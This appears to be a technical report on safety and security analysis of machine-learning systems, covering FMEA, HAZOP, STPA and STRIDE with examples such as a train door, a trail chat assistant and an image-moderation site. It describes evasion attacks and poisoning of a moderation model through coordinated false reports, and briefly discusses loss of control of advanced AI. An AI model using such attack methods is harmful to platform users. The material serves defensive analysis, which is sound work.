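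According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a component-by-component analysis such as FMEA leaves users to imagine the interactions between components. Suppose the door's controller ignores both the model and the sensor after three failed attempts to close, and closes the door, so that false alarms from a dirty lens cannot hold up the train. If a wheelchair gets stuck in the doorway, the model and the sensor both detect it, but after the third failed attempt the controller closes the door on it. An engineer might think of this while filling in the FMEA table, but no row prompts them to, because every component did what its specification required.

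### HAZOP and its guidewords

A hazard and operability study helps a team come up with failure modes. The team takes one element of the design at a time, states what it should do, and combines it with each word on a list of guidewords. Each combination that makes sense suggests a possible deviation from the intention, though some take imagination to interpret. If the deviation is plausible, the team records its causes, its consequences and any existing protection. For instance, combining "late" with the model's answer gives the third row of the FMEA table.

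The standard guidewords came from chemical plants, where "less" might mean too little water. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) reinterpreted some of them for machine learning, so that "less" can mean too little data, and added the last five in this table. The door examples are new to this report.

| Guideword | Meaning | Training data | Predictions |
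|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing of what was intended | There are no pictures taken at night | The model returns no answer |
| More | Too much | One busy station supplies most of the pictures | The model reports people in an empty doorway |
| Less | Too little | Very few pictures show children | The model finds one of two passengers |
| As well as | Something extra | Pictures of lift doors have got in | The model reports a passenger and their reflection |
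| Part of | Something missing | The pictures show only the upper half of the doorway | The model finds a body but not an outstretched hand |
| Reverse | The opposite | A bug swaps the labels "empty" and "occupied" | The model reports occupied doorways as empty |
| Other than | Something else instead | A supplier sends pictures of a different train | The answer is for the neighbouring door |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The pictures are older than the present cameras | The model checks the doorway before the last passenger reaches it |
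| Late | Too late by the clock | Corrected labels arrive a month after training | The answer arrives when the door is already closing |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | The team duplicates pictures before setting test pictures aside, so copies end up in both sets | The controller closes the door before it has an answer |
| After | Too late in a sequence | The team removes faulty pictures after training | The model checks the doorway after the train has started |
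| Wrong | A wrong setting or value | A labeller marks a passenger as luggage | The model gives the wrong number of passengers |
| Invalid | An invalid value or flow, which may conflict with other components | A box lies outside its picture | The controller expects yes or no and receives a percentage |
| Incomplete | An incomplete value | A label lacks the passenger's position | The answer does not identify the door |
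| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data | Someone has planted doctored pictures | A sticker on the platform makes the model report an obstacle |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Labellers cannot tell whether a dark shape is a person | Ice covers the lens, so any answer is a guess |

The new words vary in usefulness. "Incomplete" largely repeats "part of", and "wrong" is too general to prompt much thought. "Perturbed" is more useful because it makes a safety team consider an attacker. "Incapable" draws attention to cases without a known right answer, which the designers of a chemical plant rarely had to worry about. None of the sixteen words clearly describes gradual change. Kästner identifies drift by asking whether a detector might make more mistakes over time, but a team working quickly through the list could easily miss it.

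VDA works through a similar example, a phone app that opens a car door. Applying the guide word "wrong" to the opening signal identified the risk of unauthorised opening, caused by either a software bug or tampering. The guide warns that HAZOP has a limited ability to find risks from interactions between components and should always be combined with other methods. The results also depend heavily on the moderator and the experts taking part.

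### Looking inside the model

Qi and colleagues designed their guidewords as part of HILLS, a larger method that continues past the model's error, where Kästner stops. They demonstrated it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. HILLS divides the system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each.

The system level covers the user, the hardware and the flow of data between components. In one deviation, the detector receives no data from the camera. The robot then takes no action, the current pushes it off course, and it may drift into an unsafe area. A second guidance system, based on sound, could take over. The machine-learning lifecycle level covers steps such as collecting and labelling data. A wrong label, for example, leads to low prediction accuracy, and remedies include a sanity check on the labels. The innermost level covers the parts of the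 neural network, where an unsuitable setting in one layer can lose information from the image.

Qi and colleagues call deviations on the lower two levels "latent hazards", because a bad label can damage the robot only by first affecting something on the system level. Tracing that connection proved difficult, and they propose looking for the same guideword on different levels, so that "no localisation" in the lifecycle might help explain "no action" in the system. They concede that this works only if the analysts happened to choose the same words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, but its numbers are illustrative, and they describe its practical use as an open challenge.

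The lifecycle level seems the most useful addition because it leads to checks that a team can carry out. The innermost level is less convincing. One of its entries recommends more layers if the network extracts features imprecisely, which is ordinary tuning advice with no particular connection to docking safely. Qi and colleagues suggest that teams can skip this level once they have dealt with every hazard at the higher levels. They tried HILLS on the perception part of one vehicle and did not measure whether it finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP would.

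### Correct predictions that contribute to harm

The methods described so far are mostly used to find failures, but a learned component can also create a hazard when its output is accurate, as Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They define a hazard contribution mode as any way the component's output can lead to a hazardous system state, whether or not the component has failed.

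They distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate and whether the component is behaving as it did in validation, the testing before release. Their examples come from cars and aircraft, and each has a counterpart at the train door.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | At the train door |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance correctly, but from lane markings that roadworks have replaced | The model correctly reports that nobody is in the doorway, but a dog's lead runs through it |
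| Expected with error | A car judges the lane edge to be further away than it is, because nobody allowed for sensor errors | The model misses small children as often as it did in validation, and nobody had set a limit |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, which its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | The model correctly reports people in the doorway, which keeps the train standing in a smoke-filled station |
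| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | The model misses a passenger in a dark coat against a tunnel wall |

Whether a mode is expected affects the choice of remedy. A team can often prevent problems from expected modes, for example by adding dogs' leads to the training data. For unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues think the team will have to rely more on monitoring the running system and on the rest of the design. In the smoke-filled station, the train needs an emergency procedure rather than better training data, because the model is already right.

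If the model reports a passenger half a second late, whether the door can still stop in time may depend on how fast it is closing. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes an automated search, not tied to any particular model, for the combinations of conditions and model behaviour that could lead to a hazard. If engineers searched for one model's hazardous situations, they would have to start again after every retraining. The door's engineers could instead establish how late an answer may be at each closing speed, and hold every future model to that limit.

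Smith and colleagues leave interactions with other components out of their analysis, although they acknowledge that a component's contribution often depends on those interactions. They also say little about people. For example, platform staff who hear that a camera now finds trapped passengers may stop looking along the train before it leaves. This can make passengers less safe even if the model and the sensor perform exactly as before.

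Until recently, safety standards for cars had a similar gap. ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) discusses drivers who become complacent because they overestimate an assistance system, and recommends a broader definition that includes harm from interactions between people and the vehicle even when nothing malfunctions. A later standard, ISO 21448, addresses unsafe behaviour in systems that are technically working correctly, and VDA considers this standard especially relevant to machine learning.

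The Carnegie Mellon course has also moved away from analysing component failures. In spring 2024, the lecture *Planning for Mistakes* still taught FMEA and HAZOP alongside fault trees. By autumn 2025, it had put FMEA and HAZOP in bonus slides and taught STPA instead, with the advice to consider the entire system, including the people in it and their training and oversight.

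## System-theoretic process analysis of machine-learning products

STPA is based on Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents result from inadequate control. Control is inadequate when someone or something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. A broken part can cause this, but so can a bad rule or a missing report. Engineers who use fault trees or FMEA tables instead trace accidents to failures, so they try to make parts fail less often or put a barrier between one failure and the next.

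### Accidents as inadequate control

The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) opens with accidents in which no part clearly failed. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars were disabled during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them off.

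STAMP uses a few terms from control engineering. A controller, which can be a computer, a person, a team or a public authority, makes decisions to keep a controlled process within limits. It sends control actions, such as commands or instructions, and receives feedback about their effect. Its process model is the information it holds about the current state of the controlled process. In a person, this is usually called a mental model. A control algorithm, or in a person a decision rule, turns that information into the next action.

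The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a process model can go wrong. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs so that its software could shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers expected but had not mentioned in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

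In the driverless train, the vision model supplies feedback to the door controller. If the vision model misses a passenger in the doorway, the controller's process model represents the doorway as empty. A frozen camera image would cause the same error. In both cases, the engineer has to decide what the controller should do when its information may be wrong.

Control in STPA includes staff training, maintenance procedures, regulation and insurance. A line from a manager to the platform staff in an STPA diagram means only that the manager can give them instructions, so the analysis has to consider what happens if the staff ignore those instructions.

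### The four steps

The team begins by asking stakeholders what losses they want to prevent. For the train door, these might include an injured passenger and a late departure. The team then identifies hazards, such as the door pressing on a person, and turns each into a constraint, such as that the door must not press on a person. A further constraint is that if the door does press on someone, the system must detect the contact and release the person. The team doesn't specify a camera or a pressure sensor in either constraint, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards and subdividing them later.

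Next, the team draws the control structure, with authority running downward and feedback running upward. The railway's managers might be at the top, above the remote operators, the door controller and the door. The diagram can already expose a problem, such as an operator who can order the door to close but cannot see the doorway.

In the third step, the team examines each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard. In the last step, the team finds loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct command might not take effect. The table shows this for the command to close the door.

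| How the command can be unsafe | Unsafe control action | A loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller leaves the door open while the train departs | The train's drive system receives no signal about the door |
| Given | The controller closes the door while a person is in the doorway | A rule tells it to ignore the model and the sensor after three failed attempts |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller closes the door after the train has started | An overloaded computer delays the command |
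| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps pushing after the door has met an arm | The sensor software has crashed, and the controller treats its silence as "no contact" |

The second row covers the stuck wheelchair that the FMEA table missed. In that case the controller's process model is correct, so the fault lies in the control algorithm. This is why Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action describe the true state of the world. If the team had written "closes the door when it wrongly registers an empty doorway", it would have named one cause too early and excluded the wheelchair case.

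### A trail assistant, from losses to safeguards

Safety engineers developed these methods for systems such as railway doors. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) deliberately chose a product that looks harmless, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They based it on an existing assistant for the trail website AllTrails, which runs inside ChatGPT. When a user asks for dog-friendly trails in a particular district, the assistant fetches data from AllTrails and writes an answer. As far as they knew, its only safeguards were its developers' prompt (the standing instructions to the language model) and those built into ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for much of the listing in their analysis.

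GPT-4o was first prompted to list stakeholders, including people whom the assistant affects only indirectly. The final list had 20, among them hikers, the app's developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. For each stakeholder, the model then listed things they value and turned these into losses. For example, hikers value accurate information, so inaccurate information is a loss. This produced 145 losses.

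The model then listed 1,159 hazards, or conditions that could lead to a loss, about eight per loss. Generating them took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Many overlapped, so GPT-4o merged similar ones into 50 while people supervised how coarse the categories became. One was that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Another was that users cannot withdraw consent to the use of their data.

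Fifty hazards is still at least five times the number that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries are not hazards. One entry is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring its performance. A dashboard is a component, and its absence is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. Listing its absence as a hazard makes a particular solution look necessary before anyone has said what the monitoring should catch.

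GPT-4o helped to produce 10 to 15 candidate safeguards for each hazard. Doing this for all 50 hazards would produce 500 to 750. A safeguard could prevent the hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe. People chose three hazards to pursue: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the missing way to withdraw consent. They weighed risks and costs, then adopted, changed or combined some of the suggested safeguards, including user feedback on recommendations, automatic alerts and a simple way to withdraw consent.

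They did not pursue the hazard of sending hikers out in dangerous conditions, although it is the one most likely to get somebody hurt. They also praised the idea of connecting users' social media or fitness-tracking accounts to personalise recommendations, which would give the assistant more personal data and so make the consent hazard more serious.

Once the control structure included the new safeguards, Hong and colleagues examined one control action in detail, a data scientist changing the version of the language model or the prompt. Their checklist covers whether the action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. The "too early" and "too late" rows below paraphrase their published examples, and the other rows are further illustrations.

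| Form | Unsafe control action | A loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody changes the prompt after AllTrails starts marking closed trails differently | AllTrails does not tell the assistant's developers about the change |
| Incorrect | A new prompt demands three suggestions even when a storm has closed every trail | The team tested the prompt only in good weather |
| Too early | Data scientists upgrade the model without a thorough analysis | They trust the new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the AllTrails data |
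| Too late | Data scientists delay a needed change, and users get poor results | Too much data and poor tools keep them from seeing what is urgent |
| Out of order | They replace the model before rewriting a prompt designed for the old one | Two people make the changes without a shared schedule |
| Prolonged | They leave an experimental prompt running after complaints begin | Complaints go to customer support, which does not forward them |
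| Stopped early | They correct the prompt for English and leave the other languages unchanged | The dashboard shows only an average over all users |

According to the published "too early" entry, a premature upgrade can destabilise operations or reduce user satisfaction. Leveson and Thomas would call this a common mistake, because the entry names the result instead of the context that makes the action unsafe. A more useful entry would be "Data scientists upgrade the model when the new version does not account for closure notices." A team can test for this by giving the new version a set of closed trails and checking that it recommends none of them.

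The analysis was more successful at improving the monitoring. Hong and colleagues noticed that their first design had a dashboard but nothing to ensure that an operator looked at it, recognised problems and kept paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts and a procedure for finding and eliminating false alarms. They also made someone responsible for checking in with the operator every month, a step that an engineer who examined only the language model would have had no reason to consider.

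This position paper has one worked example. The researchers did not build the revised assistant or measure how many hazards GPT-4o missed, so the example shows that STPA can produce plausible ideas for an everyday product, but not that they would make the product safer.

### What the adaptations change

Several groups have adapted STPA for machine learning. They mostly keep its four steps and change where the control loops run, which losses count, or how the team finds unsafe actions.

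*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) treats the development team as a controller of three stages: framing the problem and choosing data; building the model; and deploying, observing and auditing it. A decision about training data is then a control action, which the team can examine for unsafe forms as it would a command to a door.

Jatho and colleagues tried the analysis on two systems. One was a score that estimates whether a patient might misuse prescription drugs, of a kind used in many US states. The programmes using it aimed to reduce opioid addiction and overdose deaths, but its developers had optimised it to reduce drug diversion, which includes the illegal distribution of prescription drugs. Jatho and colleagues found this mismatch in the first steps of the analysis by comparing the losses with the score's target. They also used the control structure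 to identify possible harms. Doctors may refuse effective treatment to protect their own records, and patients may then turn to more dangerous sources. The paper cites earlier research on similar scores in which only 11 percent of the patients in the top 1 percent by risk were true positives.

The other system was face recognition for police investigations, for which they identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. One was that developers fail to define measures of success that cover social and ethical effects. A system that is 99.9 percent accurate would still misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on 5.4 million adults in New York City.

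Both analyses relied on public documents such as manuals, patents and testimony, because the researchers had no direct access to either system. Other researchers had already found the mismatch in the prescription score. It is encouraging that the analysis found it again with fewer resources, but finding a problem that nobody on the team could have read about would be a stronger test.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Some extended STPA to attacks (STPA-Sec) or to privacy. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation. The paper also introduces DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for the stages of the machine-learning life cycle and for the layers inside a neural network. Some of the researchers behind DeepSTPA also developed HILLS, which has a similar structure.

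The demonstration of DeepSTPA used an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. One unsafe control action in the life-cycle analysis is a developer designing an incomplete reward, for example by forgetting a secondary goal. Another, in the analysis of the network's layers, is a layer scanning its input through windows that are too large, so that it extracts too little information.

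Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial", but they do not count the additional hazards. They rate DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. They say that the original STPA cannot find a badly designed reward without the life-cycle loops. That is true of an analysis limited to operation, but Jatho and colleagues covered development decisions with almost unmodified STPA by including the developers in the control structure. The layers are DeepSTPA's more distinctive addition, but they lead mostly to standard training advice, as in HILLS.

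In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) present PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline that broadens the definition of a loss to cover physical harm, poor performance, and social and ethical harms such as reduced privacy or diversity. They developed it through three case studies: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that doses insulin for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the image generators, the losses included reduced creativity and accessibility, which a traditional safety analysis would probably omit.

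In PHASE, a component's role can also change with its surroundings. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they can ignore it, but the warning system becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. One hazard in this case was a doctor misdiagnosing a baby. This could happen even if the model passed an audit of its accuracy and fairness, because a doctor could misunderstand or overtrust a warning.

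Rismani and colleagues regard one kind of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system's capabilities faster than its safeguards adapt. The idea is not entirely new, since Leveson and Thomas already list control algorithms that become inadequate as things change. It is still worth prompting analysts to consider this scenario, because a learned model may change every month.

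A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, with no separate parts for route planning or obstacle avoidance to draw in a control structure. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases and look for unsafe actions by testing each phase in simulation under increasingly difficult conditions.

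Their example was a delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. These are its success rates at flying around a tree:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In the windless test, all 20 flights reached their target, but the drone still came within 0.25 metres of the tree. It had entered a hazardous state without an accident, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles resemble those in training. The drone failed 5 percent of the time at that wind speed, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14 percent.

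The researchers then retrained the drone with wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether it performed better. There is therefore good evidence that the method can find a weakness in this drone, but none yet that it can repair that weakness.

### Labour, boundaries and missing probabilities

Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive, while Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons it required far fewer resources than older methods and found everything they did and more. For those comparisons, their handbook mainly cites presentations at STPA workshops at MIT, where Leveson works, so some caution is appropriate. The PHASE case studies took a long time. For the insulin program alone, the lead researcher met monthly with specialists for eight months.

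*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. The study concerned the reliability of a service, not a learned model, but it suggests that a company can recover the cost of the analysis if it starts with the worst losses and doesn't try to analyse everything.

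Language models reduce only part of the labour. GPT-4o listed the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards in minutes, but reading them at one minute each would take a person more than 19 hours. A team that skips the reading to save time leaves out the judgement that Hong and colleagues say developers must supply.

The results also depend on where the team draws the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, which leaves room for disagreement. The trail assistant's developers do not run AllTrails, but they could negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes to its data. If they leave AllTrails outside the boundary, they may treat outdated closure notices as bad luck.

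In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) accept that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make such judgements open to inspection but do not eliminate them. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. That would help, but it would take still more labour.

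STPA also gives no probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so a team records an unsafe control action even if a safeguard would usually catch it. Leaving out probabilities avoids the mistake of multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent, which made the train door look ten times safer than it was. But the team cannot calculate whether the door meets a railway's tolerable risk, or whether a second sensor is worth its price. It can trace each finding to a loss and deal with the most serious losses first, but two causes of the same injury will look equally urgent even if one is a thousand times more common. Where a team can measure failure rates, it makes sense to use a fault tree as well.

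Constraints may not be able to bound a very capable AI at all, and using STPA does not require assuming that they will. A constraint is a requirement on the whole system, and writing one down does not make the AI comply. The team still has to identify who could stop the AI, what feedback would show them that they need to, and whether it would reach them in time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is one of several works that apply STPA to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

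System-theoretic process analysis can reveal that nobody has adequate control of a system, which would be a reason not to deploy it, but it is less dependable as proof that control is adequate. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but that claim covers only the types. Analysts, or a language model helping them, still have to think of the situations in which each action would be dangerous. An AI that is better than its analysts at finding unusual ways to reach a goal could act in a situation they had not listed.

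## Threat modelling with data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A controller can act dangerously on wrong information, whether the cause is an accident or deliberate falsification. Hazard analysis usually deals with accidents, and threat modelling with falsification. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers use the term "threat model" differently.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

In machine-learning papers, a threat model is a set of assumptions about one attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. Suppose an image-sharing site uses a model *f* to detect depictions of violence, and an attacker wants to post a violent picture *x*. The attacker looks for a change *δ*, too small for people to notice, such that

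*f*(*x* + *δ*) = "harmless".

An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate which pixels to change. One who sees only the model's confidence that a picture is violent can try small changes and keep those that lower it. An attacker who can't see the score and has a limited number of uploads has to guess. A defence may stop one of these attackers and not another, so a paper has to state which one it assumes.

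In security engineering, threat modelling means analysing the design of a whole system to find out who could attack it, where and how. Kästner observes in *Security and Privacy* that most papers on machine-learning security study a model in the laboratory and seldom deal with decisions such as which telemetry to train on or what the product should do with a prediction. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

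Researchers at Microsoft described an attack in which added noise makes a model read a normal X-ray as abnormal, and stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, sketched the system around the model and noticed that the attacker would need permission to write the altered picture back into the clinic's image store. An attacker on an image-sharing site needs no such permission, because anyone can upload a picture. Protecting the image store can therefore defend the clinic but not the site, though the mathematics of the attack may be identical in both cases.

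### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Before looking for threats, a team states the three usual kinds of security requirement for its product. On the image-sharing site, strangers must not read private posts (confidentiality), nobody may post a call for violence in someone else's name (integrity), and the service has to keep working (availability). If the product uses a learned model, an attacker can violate all three indirectly.

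For confidentiality, the difficulty is that a model may reveal the pictures it learned from, including private pictures of someone who was harassed. Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, give a definition that covers this. Let *F* be a model trained on a data set *D*, and let *F′* be the model that results from replacing one entry *e* with a random entry *r*:

*D′* = (*D* − {*e*}) ∪ {*r*}.

The model is confidential if an observer learns no more about entry *e* from watching *F*, which was trained with *e*, than from watching *F′*, which was trained without it. Anything more the observer learns from *F* must come from *e*'s presence in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new picture by finding the most similar training picture, fails this test because it contains the whole training set. Taken literally, the definition would exclude nearly every useful model,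 because a model that learns from its data depends a little on each entry. Formal privacy methods therefore allow a small, measured difference.

Integrity is harder to protect when training labels come from users' behaviour, because people with no access to the training database can still influence its contents. Kästner counts a moderation model as unavailable in practice if it flags almost everything or almost nothing, even if every server is running.

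He recommends writing down such requirements, for example that nobody can extract violent pictures from the model. Some may turn out to be unrealistic, and many depend on the system around the model.

### Four questions and five stages

Shostack organises threat modelling around four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. Aalto University's course *Software Security and Large Language Models* recommends these questions as a starting point.

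Kästner's textbook divides the work into five stages:

1. Understand the attackers' goals and capabilities.
2. Understand the structure of the system.
3. Search that structure for threats.
4. Assess the risks and design defences.
5. Implement and test the defences.

The two schemes mostly agree, but the textbook starts with attackers, who do not appear in Shostack's questions. The image-sharing site's attackers might be teenagers who try to get a picture past the filter for bragging rights, or a government's hackers who can work on an attack for months. The hackers are harder to stop, but the site's operators may reasonably worry more about the teenagers if they expect far more of them. Shostack's last question is broader than the textbook's last stage, because a team can test all its defences successfully and still have overlooked a threat.

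Threat modelling needs people with different skills. For the pedestrian detector mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues had a security engineer lead the discussion with a solution architect and a data scientist.

### The image-sharing site as a data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram consists of external entities (outside parties), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. The team then adds trust boundaries wherever data or requests pass between parties with different privileges. The site in *Security and Privacy* has roughly the following flows, with the boundaries drawn in one reasonable way.

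| From | To | What passes | Trust boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Upload service | A picture | Public to site |
| Upload service | Inference service in the cloud | The picture | Site to cloud provider |
| Inference service | Upload service | A prediction | Cloud provider to site |
| Upload service | User | Whether the site has blocked the picture | Site to public |
| User | Reporting and sharing features | Reports and shares | Public to site |
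| Reporting and sharing features | Training database | Pictures with labels based on users' behaviour | None, if boundaries follow who runs the computers |
| Publisher of a public data set | Training database | Labelled pictures of violence | Supplier to site |
| Moderators | Training database | Labels and corrections | Staff to database |
| Training database | Training pipeline | Pictures and labels | None |
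| Training pipeline | Inference service | A new model | Site to cloud provider |

The site labels a picture as violent when several users report it, and as harmless when many people share it and nobody reports it. Both ends of this flow belong to the site, so a team could easily treat the labels as its own data, even though outsiders in effect choose them.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), written for Microsoft's engineers, recommends assuming that an attacker has compromised both the training data and whoever provides them. It describes this as a change in how engineers should view trust boundaries. This puzzled Shostack, who thought it only meant keeping track of all the existing boundaries. He is partly right about the image-sharing site, because a report crosses a boundary when the user sends it, and a careful diagram shows this.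 But the checks at that boundary can establish only who sent the report and whether its format is correct, and a false report passes both. The team therefore has to trace each label back to the people whose actions led to it, however many internal systems lie in between.

Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, show how the placement of trust boundaries affects which parts of a system are examined for threats. In their analysis of a healthcare system, they trusted elements that exchange data only within their own boundary and did not search them for threats. They drew a boundary between data preparation and model training because different teams may do the two jobs and because labelled data attract attackers. If they had put both jobs inside one boundary, they would not have examined the flow of labels between them.

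### STRIDE on uploads and on training labels

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat to look for at every element and flow of the data-flow diagram. The upload threats below come from *Security and Privacy*. The last column applies the same checklist to the flow from users' reports to training labels.

| Category | What an attacker does | Uploading a picture | Turning reports into labels |
|---|---|---|---|
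| Spoofing | Pretends to be somebody else | Uploads under another user's identity | Reports one picture from fifty accounts under fifty invented names |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Alters the picture on its way to the site | Breaks into the database and swaps labels |
| Repudiation | Falsely denies having done something | Denies an upload after the site blocks the account | Denies sending false reports, when the site has no record of which reports produced which label |
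| Information disclosure | Obtains data without permission | Gets the model's exact confidence scores | Finds out who reported a picture |
| Denial of service | Exhausts the service's resources | Sends huge numbers of very large pictures | Sends so many reports that the feature stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Does something that only others may do | Runs malicious code through a bug in the software that opens pictures | Uses a bug to write labels directly into the database |

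Many of these threats have familiar defences, such as requiring a login, keeping records and limiting the number of requests. Kästner recommends listing even the obvious threats so that somebody checks whether the defences exist.

Suppose that 200 people dislike a group of animal-welfare campaigners and report the campaigners' pictures as violent. They use their own accounts, admit what they did and use the site's own report button. If the site labels a picture as violent after five reports and each person sends ten reports a day, they can produce 400 false labels a day. The next model may then learn to block animal-welfare pictures. These people are poisoning the model, which means corrupting its training data to change its behaviour, but they match none of the six descriptions in the table. Requiring ten reports would halve the number of false labels, but it would also leave unlabelled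 every violent picture that only five to nine people report.

Kästner suggests that a single attacker could get a particular picture taken down by uploading a few similar ones and flagging them from different accounts. A few wrong labels can be enough to change the prediction for the chosen picture. The sharing rule has the opposite weakness, since a group can get the site to label violent pictures harmless by sharing them among its members without reporting them.

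In a common variant called STRIDE-per-element, the team considers only the categories assigned to each type of diagram element. Jaal and Bahsi consider spoofing and repudiation for outside parties; tampering, disclosure and denial of service for flows; those three plus repudiation for data stores; and all six categories for processes. The symbol used for the model therefore determines which threats the team looks for. Jaal and Bahsi criticise an earlier study for drawing the model as an outside party, which excludes tampering and disclosure. They draw the model registry as a data store, even though it also answers requests for predictions in their diagram. Because their scheme omits spoofing for data stores, it does not prompt the team to consider whether somebody could impersonate the model.

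*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) draws the language model as a process so that the analysis includes spoofing and elevation of privilege. This seems the safer choice when a team is unsure, because it adds only two categories to consider.

### Lists of threats to learned models

Analysts can adapt threat modelling to machine learning by working from a list of things that can go wrong. Marshall and colleagues list 11 threats, each with possible defences, a severity and a parallel in ordinary software security. They also provide questions for a security review, such as who can contribute to the training data and how the team would notice if someone had poisoned it. These questions could well have led the image-sharing site's team to the 200 reporters. The guidance is also meant to help security engineers and data scientists talk to each other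 without learning each other's profession.

Shostack welcomed the guidance but thought its emphasis on review implied that a security adviser checks the product just before launch. He proposed asking how the team *will* notice poisoned data, while the team can still change the design. He also found very little about bias, but three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity.

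*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), gives a much longer list, identifying 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system with nine components. McGraw expects that a risk to the generic system will almost certainly apply to any particular one. He also points out that some security risks need no attacker, so the list is also useful for hazard analysis. A team can compare its own diagram with the nine components to see whether it has left anything out.

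In *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack called McGraw and colleagues' list of risks an important step but criticised its organisation. For instance, it treats "data confidentiality" and "storage" as separate risks to raw data, though he would expect storage to include confidentiality. It also mixes attackers' actions, things that go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. One entry about tampering with input data is called "trustworthiness". He concluded that the list was more an analysis than a tool for analysing other systems. He suggested testing how well it works for its different readers, and guessed that it would suit specialists in machine-learning security best.

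In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy reports a similar problem from client work at Shostack's company. Engineers spend an afternoon with a catalogue of AI threats, keep finding things they already knew, and lose interest. The company sells training in a shorter method, so it has a reason to emphasise this problem, but the account is plausible because 78 overlapping risks are probably hard to get through in a meeting.

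### Starting from assets or from the diagram

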